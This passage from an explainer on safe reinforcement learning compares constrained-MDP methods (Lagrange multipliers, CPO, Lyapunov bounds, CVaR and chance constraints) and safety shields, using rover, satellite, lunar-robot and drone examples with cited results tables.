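After round 8 the multiplier is back at 4.0 and the cycle repeats. The multiplier oscillates around the correct value, 3.75, without settling there. Over the whole cycle the rover takes Edge five times and Direct three times, which is exactly the best mixture. But the policy in any single round is either too cautious or far over the limit, so the result depends on when the engineers stop training. To get the best mixture, they would have to save the policy from each round of the cycle and pick one at random before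 each drive.

Real learners change their policies more gradually, which smooths out the jumps but adds a delay. While the policy is still adapting to a higher multiplier, the cost stays above the budget and the multiplier keeps rising. By the time the cost has come down, the multiplier is too high and the robot becomes overcautious. The multiplier then falls, but the policy lags again, so the multiplier drops too low and the cost goes back over the budget. Each update to the multiplier is also noisy because the cost is estimated from a limited number of runs.

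According to *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025), if λ starts below its best value, the robot will inevitably break the limit during training.

### Keeping each update within the limit

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel, 2017) proposed an algorithm, CPO, that applies the cost limit at every policy update. CPO considers only policies close to the current one, a set called the trust region. It measures closeness by how much the action probabilities differ, averaged over the states the robot visits. Within the trust region, it picks the policy with the highest predicted return whose predicted cost is within the budget.

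The predictions use data from the current policy. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the predicted return equals the true return at the current policy and changes at the same rate for very small steps. The prediction becomes less reliable further from the current policy, so the trust region has to be small.

CPO has a bound on how far an update can exceed the limit. The paper also describes a stricter update that guarantees the limit, but its steps would be too small to be useful, particularly with discount factors close to 1. The practical algorithm also replaces the return and the cost with linear approximations, so policies may break the limit during training, as Mestres and colleagues note.

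A year later, Chow, Nachum and colleagues, in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divided the overall budget into limits for individual states. A Lyapunov function, a tool from stability theory, assigns each state an upper bound on the cost still to come. The bound at the starting state must not exceed the budget. In each state, the robot may choose only actions whose immediate cost plus the expected bound at the next state does not exceed the current bound.

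For example, if the rover is in a cell with a bound of 3%, it can take an action with a 1% chance of immediate loss when the next cell has a bound of 2%, since 1% + 0.99 × 2% is just under 3%, but not when the next cell has a bound of 2.5%. If the rover obeys this rule at each step, the total risk stays within the budget. The method needs a policy that is already safe to construct the bounds. Mestres and colleagues add that finding the bounds can take a lot of computation and that convergence proofs cover only a limited class of problems.

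### How the methods compare during training

Mestres and colleagues compared the multiplier method and CPO with their own algorithm, RL-SGF. It estimates the return, the cost and how both change with the policy, then moves the policy as far as it can toward higher return while keeping the estimated cost within the limit. They prove that if the current policy is safe and the robot completes enough trial runs, the next policy is also safe with any probability below 1 that the designer chooses. Engineers could then stop training at any time and have a usable policy.

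The test simulated a robot crossing a 10-by-10 area with five obstacles in runs of 50 steps. One version of the robot could move in any direction, and the other had to steer like a wheeled vehicle. The first started with a safe policy and the second usually with an unsafe one. The percentages are the share of all policies during training that met the cost limit, averaged over five repetitions. Returns are negative because the robot lost points for its distance from the target.

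| Method | Free-moving: within limit | Free-moving: return | Steered: within limit | Steered: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier starting at 0 | 26.68% | −52.99 | 2.17% | −60.54 |
| Multiplier starting at 4 | 85.37% | −55.53 | 83.28% | −60.66 |
| CPO | 99.88% | −41.33 | 99.72% | −61.52 |
| RL-SGF | 99.96% | −39.95 | 99.83% | −48.01 |

When the multiplier started at zero, about 1,100 of the free-moving robot's 1,500 policies were unsafe. Starting it at 4 helped a great deal. The multiplier method used one fixed step size throughout, and other settings might have done better, but the result fits the argument that this method has to break the limit to find the right multiplier.

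A policy listed as "within limit" may still collide often. The researchers designed the cost so that meeting the limit keeps the probability of a collision below β × T, where T is the length of the run and β (beta) is a number they choose. This holds only as the discount factor approaches 1, and they used 0.98, which gives a collision at the last step only 0.36 of its full weight. Even without discounting, their values for the free-moving robot give a bound of 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, so a policy could meet the limit and still collide in almost half its runs. For the steered robot the bound is 2.5, which doesn't restrict the risk at all because a probability can't exceed 1. The policies may have been much safer than these bounds in practice, but the percentages in the table don't show it.

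### A harder test in a video game

In Tomilin and colleagues' Doom tasks, the learner sees only the game screen, at 160 by 120 pixels. One task is to collect weapons without carrying too much, and another is to gather medical supplies while avoiding harmful items. The researchers tested six learners, all based on a widely used algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). They trained each one on six tasks at three levels of difficulty, for 500 million steps each and with five repetitions.

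On the easiest version of the weapons task, plain PPO, which ignores costs, earned a reward of 9.68 at a cost of 109.30. The multiplier method lowered the cost to 52.41, but the reward also fell to 7.51. A refined version of that method earned 8.99 at a cost of 49.79, the highest reward of any method that stayed within the limit.

The refinement is adapted from the controllers that keep ovens at a steady temperature. The standard multiplier update depends only on the sum of past excesses. The refined update also depends on how large the excess is now and whether it is growing, so the multiplier can rise before the cost goes far over the limit. Tomilin and colleagues found that the standard version kept costs close to the limit but fluctuated too much to meet it consistently. The refined version met it consistently and most often earned the highest reward.

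They also tried a learner that subtracted the costs from the reward. In an easy task with a rocket launcher and bystanders, its cost was 24.04, compared with 5.03 for the refined multiplier. On the hardest version of the medical task, it earned a reward of 0.01 at a cost of 0.02, so it had learned to do almost nothing. The same fixed penalty was much too weak in one task and much too strong in another, as we would expect from the rover example.

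Learners with a budget can also become too cautious. When the refined version trained only on the hardest medical task for 300 million steps, its reward was 6.65. When it trained for 100 million steps on each level in turn, its reward was 18.82, while its cost rose only from 3.89 to 4.90. Training only on the hardest task had therefore left some of the permitted cost unused and missed available reward. The tasks lack realistic physics, and the scores come from the end of training, so they exclude harm done while learning.

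### A walking robot for the Moon

Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues at the universities of Alicante and Málaga have applied constrained learning to planetary work. *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a four-legged robot trained to walk up to a target and place the end of its arm in a given position. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) presents a more demanding version with ten types of constraint. Seven are soft, including a top speed of 0.25 metres per second and limits on joint torque and foot slip. Three are hard: no part except the feet may touch anything, the body must not tip beyond 90 degrees, and no foot may hit the ground with more than 150 newtons. In lunar gravity, a harder step could throw the robot off the ground, where it has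 no control.

The team start from the CMDP definition but do not use Lagrange multipliers, which they say make training unstable and require a separate cost estimate for each constraint. Instead, breaking a constraint gives the robot some probability of losing all its future reward. For a soft constraint, this probability grows with the size of the violation, up to 25%, so a violation half as large as the worst ones seen in training has a probability of 12.5%. For a hard constraint, the probability is always 100%.

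Under this method, a robot that loses points for using energy may lose fewer by breaking a constraint. At a 25% probability of losing the reward stream, an energy penalty of 2 points shrinks to 1.5 on average, and breaking a hard constraint removes the penalty entirely. The researchers therefore use only positive rewards, including one for saving energy.

In the 2025 tests, the arm ended up 4 centimetres and 8.1 degrees from its target on average. In 2026, the errors fell to 3.22 centimetres and 6.83 degrees on easy ground, but the average position error reached 13 centimetres on crater slopes of 30 degrees. To measure the effect of the soft constraints, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues also trained a robot without them. It exceeded the knee torque limit 13.92% of the time, compared with 0.006% for the fully constrained robot. It still did the task about as well, so the reward alone did not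 discourage it from straining its joints.

The fully constrained robot still broke its speed limit 11.58% of the time, compared with at most 0.08% in the earlier 2025 version, which had the same limit. The difference is probably due mainly to distance. Targets were within 1.2 metres in the 2025 version but could be 2.5 metres away in the later one, exactly as far as the robot can walk in a ten-second run at the permitted speed. The robot had to speed to reach the furthest targets in time, and because a soft violation removes only part of the expected reward, speeding could be worthwhile. The researchers describe such limits as strong preferences, not guarantees.

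Neither version broke a hard constraint in testing, but all the tests in both papers were simulated. The 2026 result comes from 5,000 runs of ten seconds each, on easy rough ground. With no failures in 5,000 independent runs, the true failure rate could still be about 3 in 5,000. At that rate, the chance of at least one violation in an hour of operation would be 19%. The 2026 model also treats lunar soil as a springy surface and does not reproduce how loose grains behave under a load. The researchers say their next step is to run trials on a physical robot.

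## What if a limit on the average still allows rare disasters?

Suppose a rover can reach its next target by two routes. The first always delays it by 1 day. The second causes no delay in 99% of runs, but in the other 1% the rover bogs down in sand and needs 100 days to get free. The average delay is 1 day on both routes, so a CMDP that treats delay as the cost and limits its average to 1 day allows either. Planners would probably care which one the rover took, because after 100 days in the sand a solar-powered rover could face a winter it can't survive.

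The problem arises only when some bad outcomes are much worse than others. In the example of the four ways to the outcrop, every loss was equally bad, so limiting the expected cost also limited the probability of a loss.

### Three measures of bad outcomes

A chance constraint sets a maximum probability for a violation. For example, planners might accept at most a 5% chance of losing more than 10 days. Both routes meet that limit. If the planners lower the 5% to 0.5%, the second route fails. But under either limit, a loss of 11 days counts the same as a loss of 11,000.

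Value at risk (VaR) is the cost threshold for a chosen probability. The VaR at 5% is the smallest number that the cost exceeds in at most 5% of runs. It is 1 day for the first route and 0 for the second, so a planner minimising VaR would choose the second route, which has the rare disaster.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over a stated worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 5%, which is 50 runs out of 1,000. On the first route, each of those 50 runs has a cost of 1 day, so the CVaR is 1 day. On the second, about 10 of them have a cost of 100 days and the other 40 have none, so the CVaR is 1,000/50 = 20 days.

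| Measure | Always 1 day | 1% chance of 100 days | 1% chance of 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Chance of losing over 10 days | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| VaR at 5% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR over the worst 5% | 1 | 20 | 200 |
| Worst case | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |

A computer can also find the CVaR by trying different thresholds s. For a worst fraction ε,

CVaR = lowest value over all s of [s + (expected excess of the cost over s) / ε].

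For the second route, the threshold s = 0 gives 0 + 1/0.05 = 20, and every other threshold gives more. When ε is 100%, CVaR equals the expected cost. As ε shrinks, CVaR approaches the worst-case cost.

A CVaR of at most 10 days over the worst 5% of runs guarantees that the rover loses more than 10 days in at most 5% of runs. The reverse is not true, since the second route meets that chance constraint but has a CVaR of 20. But CVaR is still an average, taken over the worst runs. If the rover loses 20 days in 5% of runs on another route and none otherwise, that route also has a CVaR of 20, but it is safer than the second route for a rover that can survive 20 days in the sand but not 100.

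Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, propose six conditions for a sensible measure of risk. CVaR meets them all. VaR fails the condition that the combined risk of two robots should never exceed the sum of their separate risks. Suppose each of two rovers has an independent 4% chance of a 100-day delay. At the 5% level, each rover's VaR is 0 days, but the chance that at least one is delayed is 7.8%, so their joint VaR is 100 days. In 2014 the committee that sets international banking standards replaced VaR with CVaR for market risk.

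Adding the variance to the average cost, another common measure in robotics, has a worse flaw. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller that costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 in four equally likely situations with one that costs 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first never costs more, but the robot would pick the second because it has the lower score, 3.44 against 3.75. They consider chance constraints suitable for events that either happen or don't, such as collisions, but not for costs that vary in size.

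### Why rare outcomes are hard to learn from

The rover has a 37% chance of never getting stuck in 100 trial runs on the second route. Every estimate from those runs, including the CVaR, would then be zero.

Even when costs are less extreme, an estimate of the average uses every run, while CVaR at 5% uses only the worst one in twenty. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* reports that the relative variance of a CVaR estimate from N runs is proportional to 1/(εN), where ε is the fraction of worst runs used. Moving from the worst 5% to the worst 1% therefore takes about five times as many runs for the same precision. For a chance constraint, the relative variance is proportional to 1/(pN), where p is the probability of a violation, so engineers need more runs to measure the remaining risk as the robot gets safer.

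Learning a policy has the same difficulty, because only a few bad runs show which actions to change. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds a second learning signal based on the cost thresholds within the tail. The learner can calculate that signal from all runs, and the method needed less data in tests.

The Cantelli paper's algorithm, Canary, avoids counting violations at all. It uses an inequality that holds for any distribution of costs, provided the average is below the limit:

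probability of reaching the limit ≤ variance / [variance + (limit − average)²]

The algorithm needs only the average and the variance, which it can estimate from every run, but the bound may be far too high. The second route has an average of 1 and a variance of 99. For a limit of 10 days, the bound is 99/(99 + 81) = 55%, although the true probability is 1%.

The researchers compared Canary with two versions of CPO, one that counts violations and one that limits CVaR. Each learner had to keep the probability of exceeding a cost limit below 2%. They trained each learner 30 times on three simulated tasks: a walking robot with a limited battery, a robot crossing a field of hazards, and a small frozen lake with icy squares. "Within limit" is the share of the 30 runs that averaged at most 2% violations over the second half of training.

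| Method | Walking: within limit | Walking: reward | Hazards: within limit | Hazards: reward | Lake: within limit | Lake: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 100% | 81 | 87% | 4.0 | 87% | 0.67 |
| CPO, counting violations | 0% | 203 | 0% | 12.1 | 7% | 0.96 |
| CPO, limiting CVaR | 0% | 123 | 87% | 6.4 | 53% | 0.93 |

Canary was the safest overall, though it still broke the limit in 4 of the 30 repetitions on two tasks. It also gave up a lot of reward. Its walking robot violated the limit only 0.2% of the time, a tenth of what was allowed, but earned less than half as much reward as the robot that counted violations, which exceeded its limit in 3% of runs.

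Assuming that costs follow a bell curve would be dangerous. On the walking task, it would have made the estimated violation probability about two million times too low. Canary's advantage depends on costs being common. If a rover gets stuck in one run out of a hundred and incurs no costs in the others, the average and variance are as hard to estimate as the violation probability itself.

### A limit that holds at the start and fails on the way

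Now suppose the danger on the second route comes from a field of sand ripples that planners can't see in advance. One drive in ten runs into the ripples, and one in ten of those gets stuck for 100 days. The overall chance of getting stuck is still 1%, so at the start the CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes is 20 days, which is within the planners' limit if that limit is 20 days. But once the rover has reached the ripples, it has a 10% chance of getting stuck. The worst 5% of outcomes are then all 100-day delays, so the CVaR of the same plan is 100 days, five times the limit.

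A plan can also fail a risk limit today even though it is certain to pass the same limit tomorrow. Majumdar and Pavone give an example, and a simpler one shows why. An image due tomorrow will show either rocks or sand ahead, with equal probability. Over rocks, the rover always arrives 10 days late. Over sand, it arrives 20 days late one time in three and otherwise on time. Tomorrow, the average delay over the worst two thirds of outcomes will be 10 days in either case. Today, the worst two thirds include all the rocky outcomes and the bad sandy one, so the average is 12.5 days. With a limit of 11 days, the planners would reject the plan today but accept it tomorrow, whatever the image shows.

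This can't happen with ordinary averages, because today's average is the average of tomorrow's possible averages. That is why a computer can solve an ordinary MDP by working backwards from the end. With CVaR, the best next action can depend on how much cost the robot has already accumulated, so the state has to include that cost.

A planner can instead apply CVaR at every step, to the next step's CVaR. In the image example this gives 10 days both today and tomorrow. In the ripple example it gives 100 days at the start instead of 20, which is far stricter than a planner who asked for the worst 5% might expect. Majumdar and Pavone recommend such nested measures for sequential decisions, but admit that they are harder to interpret. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) also finds a single assessment at the start inadequate when risks change over time.

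### The same limit in every reachable state

Expected-cost limits have a similar weakness, since the expected delay rises from 1 day at the start to 10 days at the ripples. *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (Zhou, Booher and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a uniformly constrained MDP (UCMDP), in which the cost Q-value must be within the limit for every state and action that the policy has any chance of reaching. With a limit of 1 day, the rover would have to change its plan at the ripples or avoid any route that might lead there.

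Labeling dangerous states in advance and forbidding them would be simpler, but Zhou and colleagues argue that this makes a robot too cautious. In their example, two cars may meet in a narrow passage. Entering is always somewhat risky, so a car under that rule would never go through. A UCMDP allows the car to enter if its own policy keeps the expected violations low.

Taken literally, though, the definition allows almost no accidents. Each violation counts as 1, so a state where one occurs exceeds any limit below 1. The policy must then have no chance of reaching such a state, unless the run ends there.

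An exact solution would need a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state and action. Zhou and colleagues approximate this with Objective Suppression, which gives the task less weight where danger is high. During training, it multiplies the task's Q-value by exp(−κ × predicted cost), where the designer chooses κ. With κ = 3, the task keeps 74% of its weight at a predicted cost of 0.1 and 5% at a predicted cost of 1.

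This approximation no longer includes the cost limit. It also weights each state by how often the robot visits it, so rare states again have little influence on training. The UCMDP was meant to remove this weakness.

The experiments added Objective Suppression to Recovery RL, an existing method in which a second policy takes over when an action looks too risky. One test used a simulated four-legged robot among obstacles, with five training runs. The other used a driving simulator, with three repetitions.

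| Method | Walking: reward | Walking: collisions | Driving: reward | Driving: collisions | Driving: out of lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalty | 1,134 | 69.70 | 159.4 | 0.55 | 63.03 |
| Recovery RL | 1,280 | 6.47 | 124.8 | 0.24 | 33.35 |
| With Objective Suppression | 1,215 | 4.36 | 83.2 | 0.078 | 13.04 |

With κ = 3, the walking robot had a third fewer collisions than with Recovery RL alone and lost 5% of its reward. With κ = 1, which suppresses the task less, collisions fell further, to 2.93, so raising κ does not always reduce collisions. In the driving test, collisions fell by two thirds and reward by a third, which Zhou and colleagues call a small decrease. These figures are averages over runs, so they don't show whether the robots stayed within a limit in every state they could reach.

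Zhou and colleagues also tested a variant on private driving records covering thousands of miles. Compared with Recovery RL, it improved the collision rate by 2% and harsh braking by 38%. They then used it on a fleet of real vehicles and say it performed much as it had in simulation, but they give no figures.

### Planning a route when similar ground may be equally bad

Mars rover teams plan long drives from orbital maps and change the route when the ground turns out worse than expected. When boulders slowed Perseverance near the rim of Jezero Crater, its team rerouted it to an ancient river valley with easier ground. *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (Lamarre and Kelly, 2025) presents a method for planning such changes before the drive begins.

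Their map is a network of path segments. Some have a known travel time, and others may turn out to be easy or hard to cross. The rover finds out which when it reaches either end of a segment, and can then cross it or go elsewhere. The plan is a decision tree that covers every combination of discoveries, and the best plan has the lowest CVaR of total travel time.

The rover also uses what it finds on one segment to update its estimates for similar ones. Lamarre and Kelly start with 1,000 equally weighted curves, each a possible relation between the amount of rock and the probability that autonomous driving fails. After each observation, the curves that predicted it well gain weight. If a segment turns out to be hard, the rover also raises its risk estimates for segments with as much rock or more.

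The algorithm stores each possible history of the drive as a branch of a search tree, so each branch records how much time the rover has already spent. It uses every total travel time in the tree as a candidate for the threshold s in the CVaR formula. For each candidate, it works backwards to find the plan with the lowest expected excess over s, then it keeps the plan with the lowest CVaR overall. Optimistic estimates of the remaining time let it skip unpromising branches and still find the exact optimum.

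The first test was a simulated drive past Séítah, an area of uncertain ground in Jezero Crater, on a map with four uncertain segments. The rover covered 150 metres per Martian day where it could drive itself and 20 metres where humans had to guide it. The table gives travel times in Martian days for four plans, each optimised for a different worst fraction.

| Plan optimised for | Average | Worst 30% | Worst 20% | Worst 10% |
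|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 27.38 | 33.60 | 38.04 | 51.37 |
| Worst 30% | 27.74 | 32.74 | 36.30 | 44.61 |
| Worst 20% | 28.03 | 32.84 | 36.28 | 40.64 |
| Worst 10% | 38.75 | 38.75 | 38.75 | 38.75 |

The plan for the worst 20% of cases took only 0.65 days longer on average than the fastest plan and saved almost 11 days in the worst 10% of cases. The most cautious plan avoided every uncertain segment, which saved another 2 days in the worst 10% of cases but added more than 10 days to the average.

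The plan for the worst 30% began with a short detour to look at a segment the rover did not need to cross. If that segment was easy, the rover tried the shortest route, and if it was hard, the rover headed for a safer one. Nobody had programmed the rover to gather information. The detour was worthwhile only because similar ground was likely to be equally easy or hard. This plan's worst outcome was much less likely than the fastest plan's but slightly longer, so minimising CVaR did not minimise the worst case.

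A second test, near Midway, had nine uncertain segments, and hard ones were impassable. Lamarre and Kelly used entropy to measure the spread of possible travel times. When the rover ignored similarities between segments, the entropy was 2.87 bits for the average, the worst 50% and the worst 40%. When it learned from those similarities, the entropy was 2.66, 1.95 and 1.52 bits, respectively. Travel times became more predictable, but that isn't always an improvement, since the long route around all the uncertain segments has an entropy of zero.

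The search tree grows exponentially with the number of uncertain segments, so the exact method can't handle very large maps. The tests used real maps but an assumed link between terrain and difficulty. The rock values in the first test were also assumed.

### Keeping two satellites above 300 kilometres

GRACE-FO is a pair of satellites that measure Earth's gravity. Thin air slows them and they gradually sink, faster when the Sun is active. They have limited fuel for climbing back, and one has lost the instrument that measures drag. In *Verifiable Mission Planning for Space Operations*, Rommel, Hibbard and colleagues (2025) look for a plan that collects the best data and obeys two rules with probability at least 1 − δ: the satellites never drop below 300 km, and they wait at least three months between manoeuvres.

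The rules are written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. With □ for "always", X for "in the next month", ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", the specification is

□ [(manoeuvre → ¬(X manoeuvre ∨ XX manoeuvre)) ∧ ¬ below 300 km].

The formula means that every manoeuvre is followed by two months without another, and (∧) that the altitude is never below 300 km. Each run of a plan either satisfies the whole formula or violates it, so the 1 − δ bound is a chance constraint on the entire mission.

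The MDP divides altitudes from 300 to 500 km into 1,500 bands and the fuel into 500 levels. It also tracks the time since the last manoeuvre. Each month the plan specifies whether to climb and how far. Higher orbits earn more reward because they have less drag, and orbits that keep passing over the same ground earn less. The transition probabilities cover both solar activity and variations in thrust.

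Rommel and colleagues first find the plan with the highest expected reward, ignoring the safety limit, and then calculate how likely it is to obey the rules. If that probability meets the limit, the plan is also the best one within the limit, because no other plan earns more. The method offers no way to find a safer plan if it fails. The formula they print for the safety check is also flawed, because it assumes the safest action at every step. It therefore gives the highest probability of obeying the rules that any plan could achieve, which may be higher than the chosen plan's.

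They simulated the mission from May 2018 to December 2029, starting at 490 km with 5 kg of fuel. The fuel ran out in early 2025 in the worst case and lasted until 2029 in the best. For the chosen plan, they report an almost zero probability of dropping below 300 km and a 95% chance of ending above 425 km. They also give an average final altitude of 410 km, but if 95% of outcomes are above 425 km and almost none are below 300 km, the average must be at least about 419 km. The 410 km figure may describe one typical scenario.

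The thrusters have a small leak, but the model leaves out sudden fuel leaks because most fuel loss comes from daily attitude control rather than climbing. Planners can recalculate as they learn the real fuel level and solar activity. The updated plan, starting in February 2025 with 1.5 kg of fuel left, kept the satellites well above 300 km.

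## How does a shield stop unsafe actions?

A shield applies safety rules while the robot is running and blocks or replaces unsafe actions. It does this even at the start of learning, when the policy is still poor. The learner can choose freely among the remaining actions to increase the task return. Rommel and colleagues, by contrast, checked a satellite plan against its safety rules after the plan was finished.

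Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). They asked two things of a shield: the robot must never break the safety rule, and the shield must not interfere with a policy that already obeys it. Building one takes four steps:

1. Write the safety rule in temporal logic. For a rover it could be □ ¬ stuck, meaning that the rover is never stuck.
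2. Build a model of whatever affects that rule. The slope of the ground belongs in it, but the scientific value of the rocks does not.
3. Calculate in advance all the states from which the robot can go on obeying the rule.
4. At run time, allow only the actions that keep the robot in those states.

A rule can also include a deadline, such as reaching a target within 30 minutes. The model's state must then include a clock, so that missing the deadline becomes one more state to avoid.

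### A small grid worked by hand

In the grid below, a rover starts in A3 and has to reach an outcrop in C3. It can move one cell north (up), south, east or west.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | rock | rock | rock |
| **3** | start (rock) | gravel | outcrop (rock) |
| **2** | rock | steep slope | rock |
| **1** | rock | sand | rock |

On rock, the rover always moves as commanded. On the gravel in B3, it may slip one cell south whatever the command. The slope in B2 is so steep that the rover always slides south into the sand in B1, where it stays permanently.

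The shield has to find every cell where bad luck can put the rover in the sand regardless of what the rover does. Koenighofer and colleagues describe the standard method, which works backwards from the unsafe states:

- At the start, the list of dangerous cells contains only the sand in B1.
- In the first round B2 joins the list, because every command there ends in B1. A rover in B2 is not stuck yet, but it can no longer escape.
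- In the second round B3 joins, because any command there may end in B2.
- In the third round no cell joins, since each of the other nine has at least one move that is certain to end in a safe cell. The calculation stops.

The shield now forbids seven moves from the nine safe cells: three onto the gravel, two onto the slope and two into the sand. A simpler rule against driving into sand would forbid only the two moves into the sand and let the rover drive onto the slope. With the shield, the rover has to go around by the top row, which takes four moves instead of two.

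The time this calculation takes grows in proportion to the number of states and transitions in the model. According to Koenighofer and colleagues, current methods can handle models with billions of states, but real applications may need far larger ones.

### Removing actions and replacing them

A pre-shield removes unsafe actions before the learner chooses. In A3, it would offer only north and south. Several common learning algorithms have versions that accept a list of allowed actions. A post-shield lets the learner choose first and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. A post-shield is easier to add to an existing program, but the designer has to choose the replacement, which could be braking, the safe action most similar to the original, or the learner's second choice.

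Replacing actions can give the learner wrong Q-values. Suppose it commands "east" in A3 and the shield sends the rover north. If the program credits the resulting reward to "east", the Q-value of "east" will reflect the result of going north, and the learner will keep commanding "east" even though the rover has never moved east from A3. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action the rover took.

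That keeps the Q-values accurate, but the learner still gets no evidence about "east". It may keep proposing that action, and then the policy is safe only while the shield is on. Designers can reduce this dependence by also lowering the reward for risky actions, which discourages the learner from proposing them.

Shields often speed up learning because the robot spends no time on disastrous attempts. Koenighofer and colleagues tested this with a simulated drone that had to deliver packages without hitting buildings or a second drone. Their model assumed that the second drone was trying to cause a collision. Over five training runs, the shielded learner never crashed and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded learner took. The unshielded learner crashed many times before earning a similar reward.

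A shield can also slow learning, because bad experiences sometimes help a learner generalise and a strict shield may prevent it from reaching a better policy. But if the shield stays the same throughout training, any algorithm that is guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy in an ordinary MDP will still do so, because the robot and its shield together form another MDP.

### Allowing a small risk

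The grid shield treats a slip on the gravel as if it were bound to happen. On real sand nearly every move carries some risk, so a shield of this kind might forbid them all. A probabilistic shield instead calculates how likely a disaster is after each action if the robot acts as safely as possible from then on:

risk of action a in state s = total over all next states s′ of [probability of s′ × lowest possible risk in s′]

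The shield blocks the action if this risk exceeds a threshold. Suppose the rover slips on the gravel with probability 4%. The lowest possible risk in B3 is then 0.04 × 100% + 0.96 × 0% = 4%, so moving east from A3 also has a risk of 4%. A shield with a 5% threshold allows the short route across the gravel, and one with a 3% threshold blocks it.

We can apply the same 5% threshold to the four ways to the outcrop if we treat each as a single action. The shield then blocks Direct, which has a 10% risk, and allows Stay, Detour and Edge. A learner that maximises the task return picks Edge and gets 70. The constrained MDP got a return of 81.25 under the same 5% limit by mixing Edge with Direct. With a threshold of zero, the shield would allow only Stay, which a strict lexicographic ranking also chose.

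Koenighofer and colleagues tested shields with thresholds of 0%, 3% and 5% on a drone flying among buildings, where wind had a 5% chance of pushing it off course at each step. Without a shield, the drone learned to take the shortest and narrowest gap. With the 3% or 5% shield, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. With the 0% shield, it had to fly all the way around. The drone learned faster and earned higher rewards with the 3% and 5% shields than with the 0% shield or no shield.

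These shields usually look only a fixed number of steps ahead, 20 in the drone test. Without this horizon, even tiny risks become unacceptable because they accumulate. A rover with an unavoidable 0.1% risk of loss per drive has a 63% chance of being lost within 1,000 drives and will be lost eventually. But a short horizon can miss a trap. In the grid, a shield that looked one step ahead would let the rover onto the steep slope, because the sand is two steps away.

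### Why a limit on each step is not a limit on the run

Suppose the rover has to carry samples back and forth between A3 and C3. Each crossing of the gravel has a 4% risk, and once the rover is back on rock, its lowest possible future risk is zero again. A shield with a 5% threshold therefore allows every crossing. Although no single decision exceeds the threshold, the chance that the rover is in the sand after ten crossings is about 34%.

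Koenighofer and colleagues acknowledge this problem with a similar example, in which the safety limit permits a risky action once but the shield permits it at every step. They still prefer this shield to one that counts the risks the robot has already taken. They consider such counting hard to compute, and overcautious because it restricts the robot for past risks even when nothing went wrong. Banning the risky action altogether could leave the robot with no permitted action in other environments.

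A mission team that has accepted a 5% risk for the whole drive would probably want the shield to keep a running total of the risk taken so far. Work from 2025 and 2026 does this in two ways.

### Carrying the remaining risk along

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) adds a risk limit to the robot's state, which is the highest probability of disaster still permitted from there on. With each action, the learner must also set a limit for every state that could come next. The shield accepts the choice only if the average of these new limits, weighted by the probability of reaching each state, does not exceed the current limit. Each new limit must be at least the lowest risk achievable in that state, and a lost rover counts as 100%.

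For example, let a budget of 5% cover three drives, each with the same four options. If the rover takes Edge on the first drive, the level q for the rest must satisfy

0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × q ≤ 5%,

so q is at most 3.06%. After a second drive by Edge, 1.08% is left. Edge no longer fits, but Detour does, and the total risk over the three drives is 4.9%. A shield with a fixed 5% threshold would allow Edge every time, for a total of 5.9%.

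The levels can differ between outcomes. If the next images are equally likely to show firm or loose sand, the learner may reserve 8% for one case and 2% for the other. The shield also restricts the probabilities of actions, so it does not have to reject Direct outright. On a single drive, it allows the same mixture of Edge and Direct as the constrained MDP.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that a policy chosen under this shield stays within the limit for the whole run. They also prove that the best policy the shield allows is the best of all safe policies, provided that the lowest achievable risks are calculated exactly. Computers usually approximate those risks from below, which could make a dangerous state look safe, so the researchers use an algorithm that also gives an upper bound.

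The researchers compared their shield with plain PPO, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, and CPO on six simulated tasks. In one, the robot had to cross a 20-by-20 grid without falling into lava in more than 1% of runs, although 4% of its moves went in a random wrong direction. Plain PPO immediately learned to head straight for the other side, which was too dangerous. The shielded learner took much longer to find a bridge, but it stayed within the limit throughout training and earned close to the maximum reward. CPO and the multiplier method also seemed to learn the limit, but neither earned the best reward across the tasks. The researchers suspect both converge slowly when the limit is strict.

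The guarantee covers each run separately, which matters if the robot learns on real hardware. Training on the bridge task took 200,000 steps in runs of at most 600 steps, so there were at least 333 runs. A 1% limit on each run would allow more than three losses on average during training.

### What no shield can do

Suppose a rover's first leg ends at a northern or a southern site with equal probability. Each site has a safe road onward and a shortcut with a 10% risk, and the risk limit for the whole trip is 5%. A policy that takes the shortcut at either site alone has a total risk of 5%, while one that takes it at both has a total risk of 10%.

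The rover arrives in the north and its policy picks the shortcut. If the shield allows the northern shortcut and would also allow the southern one, it permits a policy that breaks the limit. If it blocks the northern shortcut, it interferes with a policy that would have avoided the southern one. The correct decision depends on what the policy would have done in the south, which the rover never reached.

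*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) uses an example like this to prove that a shield cannot always meet both demands from 2018 once some risk is allowed. For every limit strictly between 0% and 100%, there is an MDP in which no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and leave every safe policy alone. With a limit of exactly 0%, a shield can do both. The 2025 method avoids this conflict by making the learner declare its risk levels for both sites before it sets out, for example 10% for the north and 0% for the south.

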